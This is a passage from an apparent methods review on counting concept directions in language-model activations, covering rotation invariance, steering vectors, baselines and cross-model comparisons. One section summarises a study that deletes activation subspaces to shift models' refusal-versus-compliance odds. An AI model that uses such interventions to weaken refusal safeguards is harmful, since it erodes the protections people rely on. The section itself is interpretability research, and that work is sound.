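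The appeal is that the data set their own threshold. The weakness is in step 2, because the columns depend on the coordinate system.

Suppose an activation has two entries, (√2·z, 0), where z has variance 1. The variances along the principal components are 2 and 0. Shuffling the first column only reorders its values, and the second column is all zeros, so every shuffled table also has variances of 2 and 0. The real top variance does not exceed the threshold, so the count is zero.

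If we now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the activation becomes (z, z). The variances along the principal components are still 2 and 0. But shuffling now breaks the correlation between the two columns, and with about 100 tokens the top shuffled variance will rarely exceed 1.2. The real value of 2 is well above that, so the count is one.

### Rotating a model without changing what it does

A language model's residual stream can be rotated in the same way without changing any output, as long as the neighbouring weights are changed to undo the rotation. Any rotation works in models that use RMSNorm, which rescales each activation by its overall size. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of an activation's entries, so in models that use it the rotation must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

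In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) used such rotations to test parallel analysis on the realistic task of deciding whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Parallel analysis selected a subspace from the text's activations, and the score was the share of the answer's activations that lay inside it. A text passed if its score reached a threshold chosen on separate examples.

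Karasan tested five models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on financial reports, scientific papers and general-knowledge questions. Five rotations of each model gave 75 comparisons (5 models × 3 kinds of text × 5 rotations), each using 100 texts. The rotated models produced the same test outputs as the originals, apart from tiny rounding errors.

After rotation, the component count changed for 79 percent of the texts in the median comparison, and the decision changed for 26 percent. Random shuffling explains very little of this. When Karasan reran the analysis of the four RMSNorm models with a new shuffling seed and no rotation, none of the 1,200 decisions changed, and the median rate of changed counts was 6 percent, compared with 76 percent for rotation in the same models.

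The main pipeline also rescaled every entry to the same variance before the analysis. Since this rescaling depends on the coordinates too, a control used only centring, which leaves the spectrum exactly the same after a rotation. Rotation still changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. The shuffled reference must have caused these changes, because everything else used to compute the count stayed the same.

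Rotation changed the count in 79 percent of cases, but most changes were small. The median change was 2 components, the median count before rotation was 39, and no count moved by more than 12. A change from 39 to 37 doesn't matter for a rough description of a text's activations, but it does matter if someone wants to interpret a gap of two components between texts or models.

The 26 percent of decisions that changed also shouldn't all be attributed to the component count. Rescaling after a rotation changes the activations that go into the score, so some decisions could change even if the number of components stayed the same. The score was also a fairly weak classifier, with a median AUROC of 0.70, so many texts may have been close to the threshold.

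### Why a better shuffle won't solve it

Karasan proves that no reference built only from the activations, however cleverly, can do all of the following:

- keep the exact set of values in every coordinate
- rotate along with the data when someone rotates the coordinates
- remove the correlations between coordinates.

Any direction can become a coordinate after some rotation, so a reference with the first two properties must keep the exact set of values along every direction. Those sets together determine all the activation vectors, so the reference can only be the original activations in a different order, with all their correlations intact. The proof requires that every rotation be allowed, which is true of RMSNorm models. For LayerNorm, Karasan instead gives an example like the one above, in which an allowed rotation changes the count from zero to one.

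The solution is to give up one of the three. One option is to give up the exact values and use a reference of Gaussian noise with the same total variance as the data and no preferred direction. This changes the question slightly, because any spectrum more uneven than such noise would produce then counts as structure.

Karasan also tested two scores that need no reference. One keeps the smallest number of components that hold 90 percent of the variance. The other weights every component by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the component's variance and ρ is a tenth of the average variance, so there is no cutoff to choose. Rotation changed both scores by less than 0.0000001. Their median AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.71, about the same as with parallel analysis.

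Other measures also stay the same under rotation. The participation ratio depends only on the spectrum and TwoNN only on distances, and a rotation preserves both. The permutation test that Xu and colleagues used for their shared subspace is also unaffected, because they shuffled whole activations between concepts rather than single entries. Neuron counts do change, because a rotation mixes every neuron with the others. But a measure can be stable and still uninformative. The 90 percent rule gives the same answer in every rotated version of Qwen3-8B, and at most layers that answer would be one, because of a single oversized coordinate.

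### Different vectors with the same effect

Even in fixed coordinates, a model's behaviour may not determine a single direction. Researchers add a steering vector to an activation to change what the model writes, for example to make the text more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors must have the same effect.

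Adding a small multiple αv of a vector v to the model's activations changes its output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of slopes of each output score with respect to each activation entry. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ has approximately the same effect as v. For example, if the output changes by v₁ + v₂, the vectors (3, −2) and (−2, 3) both change it by 1, although they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92.

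The algebra is sound, but it requires a v₀ that has no effect on any prompt, and J differs from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many dimensions such vectors could span from how little activations vary along most directions. This estimate is indirect, because low variance doesn't imply low influence. They also used 200 prompts, which can show variation in at most 199 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, whatever the model does.

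For five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and scored the resulting texts with classifiers. The average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. The added vectors had length one, so this is a demanding test only if the steering vectors weren't much longer.

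They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the texts they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar texts, so the significance of this result depends on how strongly each vector changed the sentiment.

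The outputs also differed. Steering Llama towards formality moved its output scores by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 64. For truthfulness in Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the scores slightly more than the steering did. These experiments are decent evidence that different vectors can produce the same result on a particular classifier, but they don't show that the vectors have the same effect on the model.

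### When the count survives

If one direction is enough in every run, the count is still one even when the direction differs between runs. The vectors (3, −2) and (−2, 3), for example, are each enough alone. But when the directions differ, the results don't support a claim about which direction the model uses, or a plan to monitor or delete that particular direction.

Collecting directions from several runs and reporting their rank gives the wrong count. For example, (3, −2) and (−2, 3) span a plane, which suggests two dimensions, but the output depends only on the sum of the two entries. Ten runs could return ten independent directions for an effect that one direction can explain.

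The rank of a single fit can be misleading for the same reason, unless training keeps it low. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, the unrestricted map for GPT-2 small used nearly every available dimension, even though rank 64 was almost enough.

Fitting again at a higher rank can tell these cases apart. If one direction from any run switches 95 percent of the answers and the best pair also switches 95 percent, the runs have probably found different versions of one effect. If each direction switches half the answers and the pair switches nearly all of them, the behaviour needs both directions, and a count of one was too low.

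## How can the measure be tested where the right answer is known?

A count can stay the same across seeds, prompts and coordinates and still be wrong, because a procedure can make the same mistake every time. Researchers can find such mistakes by running the whole procedure on cases where they already know the number of directions. The table lists tests and the error each one catches. Their order matters because a failure in an early test makes later results hard to interpret.

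| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Synthetic activations with a known number of relevant directions | The count follows noise, correlations or sample size instead |
| Networks with a known mechanism | The count includes directions the network doesn't use |
| Null baselines | The procedure returns a result when there is nothing to find |
| New seeds, new data splits and a function-preserving rotation | The count or the directions depend on arbitrary choices |
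| A second method | The result comes from one method's assumptions |
| New prompts and a new answer format | The count describes the topics or the format |
| A threshold fixed in advance | Researchers choose the threshold that suits the result |

### Planting a known number of directions

Some planted cases are small enough to solve by hand. Suppose each activation has 64 entries. Eight contain irrelevant values with a variance of 10 each. A few others contain independent quantities with a variance of 1 each, which a probe has to predict, and the rest are zero. A simple network outputs some or all of the planted quantities and uses nothing else. We can rotate the coordinates, and adjust the network's weights to match, so that no quantity lines up with a single entry.

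All three counts use a 90 percent threshold. For the variance count, this is 90 percent of the variance in the activations. For the probe count, it is 90 percent of what an unlimited linear regression explains, and for the retention count, it is 90 percent of the variance in the network's output. The table shows what each count should return with unlimited data.

| Planted case | Quantities planted | Quantities used | Variance count | Probe count | Retention count |
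|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to find | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One quantity | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Four quantities | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Eight quantities, two of them used | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Four quantities with correlations of 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Four, plus noise of variance 1 in every entry | 4 | 4 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Four, plus an irrelevant entry of variance 9,900 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

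The variance count is eight whether the activations contain zero, one, four or eight planted quantities, because it counts the irrelevant entries. When the network uses only two of the eight quantities, the probe count should be eight and the retention count should be two. A procedure that returned the same number for both counts would be wrong.

In the correlated case, even a perfect measure may not return the planted number. With correlations of 0.9, the average of the four quantities explains 92.5 percent of their variance, so one direction is enough to pass a 90 percent threshold. A 99 percent threshold would return four. With ten independent quantities, the right answer at 90 percent is nine rather than ten. Researchers therefore need to work out the expected answer for their own threshold before they run the test.

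Researchers should also repeat the test with realistic sample sizes, since a probe with more weights than examples can fit pure noise. If the probe is trained to predict four columns of random numbers from 50 of the noisy activations, a count of directions based on training error would usually be four, but a count based on held-out data should be zero.

Synthetic activations can also be too regular to be a good test. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) examines partial least squares, which builds a subspace by repeatedly adding the direction that covaries most with an outcome. In one experiment, a single planted direction explained 70 percent of the variance in the outcome, but the method returned six components when the inputs were GloVe word embeddings. According to the paper, the count depends on how the inputs vary, not on the number of planted directions.

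The method can need more than one component even when the outcome depends on a single direction, and a test that used only synthetic inputs with equal variances would miss this. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, have variances 4 and 1, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂. Their covariances with the outcome are 4 and 1, so the method starts with the direction (4, 1)/√17 instead of (1, 1)/√2. This first component explains 89 percent of the outcome's variance, and the method needs a second for the rest. If both inputs had the same variance, one component would be enough.

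### Networks with a known mechanism

Planted activations are enough to test a variance or probe count, but testing a retention count also requires a network that uses the planted directions. One way to get such a network is to write it as a program. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns human-readable code in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. The programmer knows what each layer computes, so the paper proposes using these models as test cases, and eventually benchmarks, for interpretability tools.

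Working out the right answer still takes some care. Suppose a program stores a variable with five possible values by setting one of five entries to 1 and the others to 0. The entries always add up to 1, so the activations vary along only four directions. A count of four is therefore correct, but someone who expected five might mistake it for a bug.

Another option is to train a network on a task with a provable minimum rank. *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026) does this with networks that store associations in a matrix. In 16-dimensional networks with eight items to store, the part of the matrix that acted on those items had an effective rank of 8.000 in one run and 7.999 in another. The rest of the matrix also had full rank, although the task didn't require it. A strict rank count for the whole matrix would therefore be about 16, twice the rank the task needs.

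The study also limited the rank during training to find where performance dropped. But it kept only one result for each setting, so a failure could mean either that the limit made the task impossible or that the training run went wrong. Kean and Boix-Adsera's search had a similar problem in Qwen's early layers. Repeating the training with several seeds would help separate the two explanations.

### Random directions are a weak baseline

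Nobody knows the right number of directions in a real model, but researchers can construct cases where the measure should be zero. The most common baseline replaces the learned subspace with a random one of the same rank. This baseline is very easy to beat in a wide model.

A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures a share k/d of the variance on average. Because every orientation of the subspace is equally likely, the average of its projection matrix UUᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ sum to k and those of cI sum to cd, so c = k/d. With k = 2 and d = 4,096, the average share is 0.05 percent, however the variance is distributed.

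Directions drawn from within the span of the data are a stronger baseline than directions drawn from the whole space. Suppose the activations of a 4,096-dimensional model vary along only seven directions, with variances of 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5. A random direction in the whole space captures 0.02 percent of the variance on average, while a random direction within the seven-dimensional span captures 14 percent. The difference between two randomly chosen activations captures more, about 26 percent if the data are Gaussian, because it tends to point where the activations vary most. A learned direction that captures 10 percent of the variance would therefore capture about 400 times as much as the first baseline but less than the other two.

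*Beyond Accuracy* compares its language subspaces with a random subspace and with the top principal components, which are found without language labels. The second comparison is more informative because it shows whether the labels contributed anything beyond selecting high-variance directions.

Random directions are a much stronger baseline for probes than for retention tests. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that if activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, their values along m or more random directions almost certainly contain all the information in them. With m = 50 and d = 4,096, fifty random directions capture only about 1 percent of the variance, so they can look useless in a retention test. A probe can still recover all the information by rescaling and recombining the fifty values.

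A baseline's score may also be far from zero. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* counts the directions needed to switch a model's answer, and in its tests, swaps along random directions switched about 58 percent of the answers. The paper reports its results as margins over this baseline. A success rate of 90 percent is only 76 percent of the way from the baseline to 100 percent.

### Large effects that are not selective

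*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (June 2026) illustrates how much depends on the baseline. It sorted requests that models tend to refuse into five categories, such as copyright and deception. For each category, it took activations from pairs of prompts, one telling the model to comply and the other telling it to follow safety policies strictly. It then computed the difference between the two activations in each pair and used the top two principal components of these differences as the category's subspace.

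The study then deleted each subspace and measured how much this changed the log odds of refusing versus complying. The table shows averages over the last 12 layers.

| Model | Category's own subspace deleted | Another category's subspace deleted | Random subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

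The main text puts the learned subspaces' effects at 147 to 319 times those of random ones. The text of an appendix gives the range as 24 to 319, and the ratios for single layers of Mistral run from 11 to 366. These large ratios don't show that a subspace is specific to its category, because deleting the subspace for a different category had 91 to 96 percent of the effect of deleting the right one (middle column). The study itself stresses this lack of selectivity, and notes that the largest effect on another category matched or exceeded the effect on the category itself in all three models.

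The random baseline is enough to show that these subspaces matter to refusal, but not that each one is specific to its own category. A comparison with the other categories suggests that they mostly aren't specific.

The same problem affects the study's stability check. Subspaces refitted on resampled training examples overlapped by 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral, hundreds of times the random value. But subspaces for different categories overlapped by 0.67, 0.27 and 0.33 on average. The comparison is rough because the stability figures come from one layer and the others from twelve. Still, Gemma is the only model where a category's subspace looks clearly more similar to its refitted version than to other categories' subspaces.

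### How many random draws are enough?

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied how the direction for a concept, such as sarcasm or urgency, changes from layer to layer in 29 models. One control compared deleting the concept's direction with deleting each of ten random directions. Deleting the concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3 percent on average, and deleting random directions reduced it by 0.07 percent. In all 472 combinations of model and concept, deleting the concept's direction reduced the separation more than deleting any of the ten random ones.

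Even so, no single combination reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With B random draws, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of draws that do at least as well as the real result)/(B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value with ten draws is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. Henry points this out and relies instead on the consistency across combinations. This is reasonable for the overall claim, but not for a claim about one concept in one model.

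Henry also warns against treating the ratio between the two reductions as an effect size. The median ratio was about 2,550, but the effect of a random direction is roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, d. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the ratio, even if the concept's direction has no greater effect.

More draws wouldn't fix a badly matched control. Henry tested whether deletion works better at the layers just after a concept's direction stops changing. The chosen layers beat an early control in 361 of 382 cases (94.5 percent), which seemed to confirm this. But the method deleted directions at an average of 2.57 layers, while the control deleted them at only one, usually much earlier in the model. When Henry matched both the number of layers and their depth, the chosen layers won in 263 of 493 cases (53.3 percent), which is no better than chance. Henry withdrew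 the claim in the revised paper, posted in August 2026 after a first version in May.

### Testing against an untrained model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes and other methods also return plausible findings for networks with random weights. It proposes treating every finding as a statistical estimate and comparing it with what the same method returns on a randomised model.

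In the paper's test, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of the same analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

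The other layers may still contain the information despite these results. A random layer scrambles its input but passes much of it on, so a probe can still work out which words a text contains. The comparison measures how much training adds to that. In the paper's third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M and a version with everything except the word embeddings randomised. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the model they were clearly ahead of the random ones.

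When counting directions, researchers should compare the whole curve of accuracy against k. An untrained model can have a low count only because there is little to decode, as with some of Hernandez and Andreas's control tasks.

Shuffled labels can also produce a misleading count. Suppose the count is the smallest number of directions with which a probe comes within five percentage points of the unlimited probe's accuracy. On shuffled yes-or-no labels, the unlimited probe and a one-direction probe both get about 50 percent of held-out examples right, so the count is one even though the labels are pure noise. The procedure needs an extra rule that returns no count unless the unlimited probe clearly beats chance.

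To check a retention result, one can test whether the same search can make the trained model produce arbitrary answers, as Arora and colleagues did in their control. This is better than using an untrained model as a baseline, because an untrained model has no behaviour to preserve.

Beating any of these baselines doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. *The Dead Salmons* calls this the deeper problem, because several incompatible explanations can fit a model equally well and all beat a random network.

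### Checks on the real model

Before using a score to judge whether a subspace is repeatable, it helps to test the score itself. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for the average squared cosine between subspaces, in a model that predicts protein structure. The score was 1.00 for two descriptions of the same plane and close to the expected value for a random subspace. It fell smoothly as noise was added to a copy of a known subspace. The study then scored features for the 20 amino acids, which should be stable between training runs. They scored 0.85 when paired by direction, but only 0.36 when paired by when they were active. A score of 0.36 for an unfamiliar feature paired by activity would therefore be weak evidence that the feature is unstable.

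Repeatability tests should also compare subspaces, as well as single vectors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) planted features within a two-dimensional subspace of a 32-dimensional space. Training with different seeds recovered different vectors, but each set spanned nearly the same plane.

A calculation can guarantee some of the agreement it measures. Henry measured how well a concept's direction carries over to the next layer and got an average cosine of 0.906. But in 45 percent of the comparisons there was no next layer, so the calculation compared the final layer with itself and returned exactly 1. Without those cases, the average was 0.828.

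The next check is whether methods that measure the same thing agree. A variance count and a retention count measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong, as Quemy's results show. Even methods that measure the same property can differ in how many directions they are able to find. *Beyond Accuracy* finds language subspaces either from the average activation in each language or from the differences between translations of the same problem. With 11 languages, the first method can return at most ten directions, while the second has no such limit. If they returned 10 and 15, the gap might come entirely from that limit.

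A deletion also needs to be checked to see whether it removed the information it targeted. Henry reports that deleting a concept's direction lowered a probe's score on held-out data from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2, but left it at about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B. Since the deletion removed almost no readable information from Gemma, its effects there are little evidence of how the model uses the concept.

Testing on new prompts shows whether the result depends on the original examples. In Henry's early data, the layers chosen by the method beat the comparison layers for only 7 of 17 concepts in OPT-6.7B, and Henry thought this was a peculiarity of the model. With 250 pairs of examples per concept, the chosen layers won for 13 of the 17. Testing with a new answer format is just as important for late layers, where Kean and Boix-Adsera found a subspace that had more to do with the labels "1" and "2" than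 with the logic task.

Finally, researchers should choose the threshold before they see the results. *When the Gradient Sees Rank* registered its measures and decision rules before training. It also states what would count against its conclusions, such as a network with one dimension too few reaching 90 percent of normal performance in several settings. Henry's paper shows the risk of choosing an analysis afterwards. After the matched control removed most of the effect, Henry tried eight reasonable combinations of exclusions and statistical summaries on what was left. Only one of the eight gave a significant result (p = 0.037). Someone could have reported that result alone as a discovery, but Henry took the pattern as a sign that the effect was unstable.

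### Are planted cases too easy?

Planted cases leave out much of what makes language models hard to analyse, so a procedure can pass every planted test and still fail on Qwen or Gemma. *Tracr* acknowledges that compiled models are limited in realism and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

This objection limits what we can conclude when a measure passes, but it makes a failure more informative. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) deliberately uses a small synthetic model with known features to make the test as favourable as possible. It examines sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers usually score them by how closely a dictionary direction matches a known one. But a direction can match almost perfectly and never become active, because a separate part of the autoencoder controls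 when it is used. The score doesn't measure whether a direction becomes active, so it has the same flaw when applied to a language model.

Researchers can also make planted cases harder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic activations with superposition and 16,384 known features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. It tests the scores people use on real models, as well as the autoencoders, by checking whether those scores rise and fall with the autoencoders' true quality.

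Another option is to plant a signal in real activations. One can flip a coin for each activation, add or subtract a small vector depending on the result, and check whether a probe finds the new direction. Shrinking the vector until the probe misses it gives a detection limit. This limit is probably the most useful result of a planted test, because it shows which directions the procedure could have detected. If the procedure only finds directions that improve accuracy by at least three points, a count of two means two directions of at least that strength, plus possibly many weaker ones.

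Planted tests can't show whether the labels in a real dataset are right, because planted labels are correct by construction. In the original data for one of Henry's concepts, data theft, about 72 percent of the pairs had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the swaps were random, the difference between the averages of the positive and negative examples would point the opposite way and have 44 percent of its proper length. The directions computed from two halves of the data could still agree well. Human raters also found that the negative examples for three of the 17 concepts were often opposites instead of neutral texts. For instance, examples meant to have no moral content described morally bad acts. A probe separates such pairs easily, so people have to read the examples to find this kind of error.

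## When does a difference in counts show a difference between model families?

A procedure that finds planted directions and passes the checks on a real model can give a trustworthy count for that model. Comparing families is harder because they differ in size, vocabulary, training data and skill, and any of these can change a count. For example, Kean and Boix-Adsera preserved logical inference with two directions in Qwen3-8B and one in Gemma-4-12B. Their data couldn't show that Qwen models need twice as many directions as Gemma models, and they don't claim that it does.

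### What has to match

Researchers can deal with an unwanted difference by matching the model families on it, or by measuring its effect and adjusting for it. The table lists the main unwanted differences.

| What differs | How it can change a count | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Chance overlap and the highest possible count both depend on it | Report the count and its share of the width |
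| Depth | Counts change from layer to layer | Compare at the same fraction of the depth, and show every layer tested |
| Tokenisation | The last token may be a whole word in one model and a fragment in another | Read activations at the same point in the text |
| Prompts | More varied prompts add directions, and too few prompts hide them | Use the same prompts, and the same number |
| Intact accuracy | The same drop is a bigger loss for a weaker model | Use recovery, and leave out tasks near chance |
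| Outlier coordinates | One coordinate can swamp the variance or stall a search | Report results with and without it |
| Fitting effort | A poor search returns a count that is too high | Give every model the same number of steps and restarts, and check that the fits converge |

The activations must also come from equivalent places in the two architectures. Jiang warns that a Mamba layer returns its output separately from the earlier residual stream, so reading only the stream gives the activation from one layer too early.

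The Qwen and Gemma counts fail several of these conditions. They were taken at different relative depths, layer 22 of 36 in Qwen (61 percent) and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma (44 percent). The rank needed for logic generally fell with depth, so matching the depths would probably not remove the difference between the counts. A better search in Qwen might, because each count is only an upper bound.

### The same drop can be a different loss

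Kean and Boix-Adsera also tested both models on multi-step deduction. Each prompt gives statements about invented categories, such as "All grixs are cumps", and the model judges whether a conclusion is true. Qwen got 73.6 percent right, only 23.6 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and Gemma got 98.9 percent right, 48.9 points above it.

If deleting a subspace lowers each model's accuracy by ten points, Qwen loses 42 percent of its above-chance accuracy and Gemma only 20 percent. Recovery corrects for this difference, which is why Kean and Boix-Adsera say that comparisons between models on this task must be normalised. But recovery doesn't correct for noise. To keep 90 percent of its above-chance accuracy, Qwen can lose at most 2.4 points and Gemma 4.9. With 256 test items, the standard error of Qwen's accuracy would be about 2.8 points, so its count could easily change from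 one test set to another.

Equal accuracy isn't enough either, because models can reach the same score by different methods. In an earlier version of the deduction task, every false conclusion used a category the prompt hadn't mentioned. The rule "answer true if the word appears above" got all 800 items right, and Qwen scored 99.8 percent. Two models could have tied on that version even if one made the deductions and the other only looked for the word. Their direction counts would then describe different behaviours.

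### Eighteen models and a count that hardly changes

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) has the most extensive comparison, covering eighteen models from what Guda counts as six families: Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Ten are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. The other eight are the untuned "base" versions of eight of those ten.

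Guda's method starts from the token the model predicts next. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token, called the unembedding vector. The method divides activations into four parts.

1. For each prompt, record the activation at the last token and remove the part along the predicted token's unembedding vector. This part is P.
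2. Collect what remains from all the prompts, find its principal components, and calculate the participation ratio. Round the ratio to a whole number k and keep the top k components. This part is D.
3. Remove D and repeat step 2 on what is left. This part is S.
4. Call everything else F.

One set of 224 "constrained" prompts has 14 questions, each worded in 16 ways, with one-word answers. A second set has 96 openings for the model to continue, such as "The grief hit her suddenly in the middle of the grocery store." The table gives participation ratios for the tuned models, averaged over five depths.

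| Model | Width | D, constrained | S, constrained | F, constrained | D, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 33.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 42.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 2.3 | 11.8 | 48.2 | 17.5 |
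| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 17.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 4.7 | 11.1 | 44.0 | 15.5 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 4,096 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 61.1 | 23.4 |

On the constrained prompts, the ten tuned models average 3.97 ± 0.75 for D and 10.5 ± 1.5 for S (± standard deviation across models). Guda concludes that a model reads out its next token through a narrow "prediction interface" made up of P, D and S, and that the size of this interface doesn't depend on the model's width.

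Guda also tried five other estimators: the stable rank, the entropy-based rank, and the number of components needed for 90, 95 and 99 percent of the variance. All six ranked D below S and S below F in every model. We may learn little about language models from this ordering, because removing the largest components from a spectrum usually leaves a flatter one. For example, if 200 variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the participation ratio is 21, and removing the top 21 components raises it to 120.

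### Could the procedure have created the constancy?

Guda keeps between 2 and 12 components for D and between 4 and 16 for S. Limits like these could make different models look the same. This happened with the ranks on the open-ended prompts, where all ten tuned models reached the upper limits of 12 and 16.

This problem doesn't appear to affect the participation ratios in the table. Guda reports that the limits never took effect on the constrained prompts, where the chosen ranks averaged 4.0 for D and 10.4 for S. On the open-ended prompts, six of the ten values for D are above 12, the maximum possible for a 12-dimensional subspace, so those values can't come from the limited subspaces. The limits do affect Guda's intervention experiments on open-ended prompts, which rotated the activations within D or S during text generation. Those experiments used 12 dimensions for D and 16 for S in every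 model, so they don't show that the models' own dimensions are equal.

It is less clear whether each ratio describes the full spectrum or only the components kept, because Guda describes the measurement in both ways. The choice can change the result. For example, the variances 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 have a participation ratio of 3.2, but keeping only the top three lowers it to 2.1. The published averages fit the full spectrum better, because the ratio for k components can't exceed k, and the ratios for S average 10.49, slightly more than the average rank of 10.4.

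Guda answers the charge of circularity by arguing that the rank depends on each model's own spectrum, so D and S would have grown if wider models had more high-variance directions. The same measure also rose from about 4 to about 14 when the prompts became open-ended, and it reached 65 in F. This is a good answer because the procedure could have detected growth with width, so the lack of growth is informative.

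However, the count is better supported than its link to prediction. Guda found that the predicted token's direction is about 84 degrees from the main axes of variance on the constrained prompts, so removing it probably changes the spectrum very little. D may therefore be close to the ordinary participation ratio of the last-token activations. Guda acknowledges that the study didn't repeat the decomposition with a random direction or another token's direction in place of the predicted token's. Without that test, a stable value for D isn't evidence of a special interface for prediction.

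### How constant is the count?

Across the ten tuned models, the correlation between D and width was 0.27, which was not statistically significant. But ten models are too few to conclude that the correlation is zero, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.77 even if we treat the models as independent.

Pairs of models from the same family are more informative. Llama 70B is twice as wide as Llama 8B, and D is 4.0 in both. Growth in proportion to width would have taken D to 8.0, so this is strong evidence against it. The results for the base models are less consistent. D rose from 2.89 to 4.96 between the two Llama sizes and from 3.64 to 5.36 between the two Gemma sizes, but fell from 5.30 to 4.94 in Qwen. Guda describes this as no systematic expansion. But D rose in two of the three families, and each family has only two sizes, so slow growth remains possible.

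The prompts may also explain part of why the counts are similar across models. Fourteen questions can differ along at most 13 independent directions. The 16 wordings come from four two-way choices, such as whether to add a cluttered preamble. If each choice shifted the activations in the same way for every question, the choices would add at most four directions, for a total of 17 in any model. Guda's estimate for the interface, 1 + D + S, is about 15.5. The real activations are more complicated, since F has a participation ratio of at least 33, but similar counts are less surprising when every model gets the same 14 questions.

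Guda agrees that the dimension of the interface depends partly on what the prompts require. D is therefore a poor measure of how model families differ in general.

### The families change places

On the constrained prompts, D is larger in both Gemma models than in either GPT-OSS model. On the open-ended prompts, the order reverses, and GPT-OSS has roughly two to three times as many dimensions as Gemma. Even on the constrained prompts, S is larger in GPT-OSS. Which family appears "higher-dimensional" therefore depends on the choice of prompts and measure.

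Families do seem to differ in the open-ended results. In the four families with two tuned models each, D averages 7.6 for Gemma, 10.0 for Llama, 13.6 for Qwen and 17.5 for GPT-OSS. Two models of the same family differ by at most 3.4. An analysis of variance on these eight values, which compares the spread between families with the spread within them, gives a p-value just under 0.01. For D on the constrained prompts, the p-value is above 0.1.

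This calculation uses eight numbers and was chosen after seeing the table, so it suggests a hypothesis to test on new models. The hypothesis should also mention the prompts. The data fit the claim that GPT-OSS activations vary along more directions than Gemma activations when the models continue short openings, but not the broader claim that GPT-OSS uses more directions.

The sizes of the gaps are uncertain too, because 96 prompts are few for a participation ratio above 20. The approximate correction for sample size would raise Mixtral's 23.4 to about 31 but Gemma 27B's 5.9 only to 6.3, so the uncorrected numbers probably understate the difference. The counts also vary with depth. For the GPT-OSS models, the standard deviation across the five depths is about 7, so a comparison at one layer could give quite different results.

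### Comparing outputs instead of activations

Some of these problems disappear if researchers compare models' predictions. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gave ten models the same contexts. For every pair of contexts, Picozzi measured how far apart each model's two next-token distributions were, using the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure for probability distributions. Two models agree if they rank the pairs in a similar order from near to far. The models don't need a shared vocabulary or shared coordinates, and changing a model's internal coordinates without changing its outputs doesn't affect the result.

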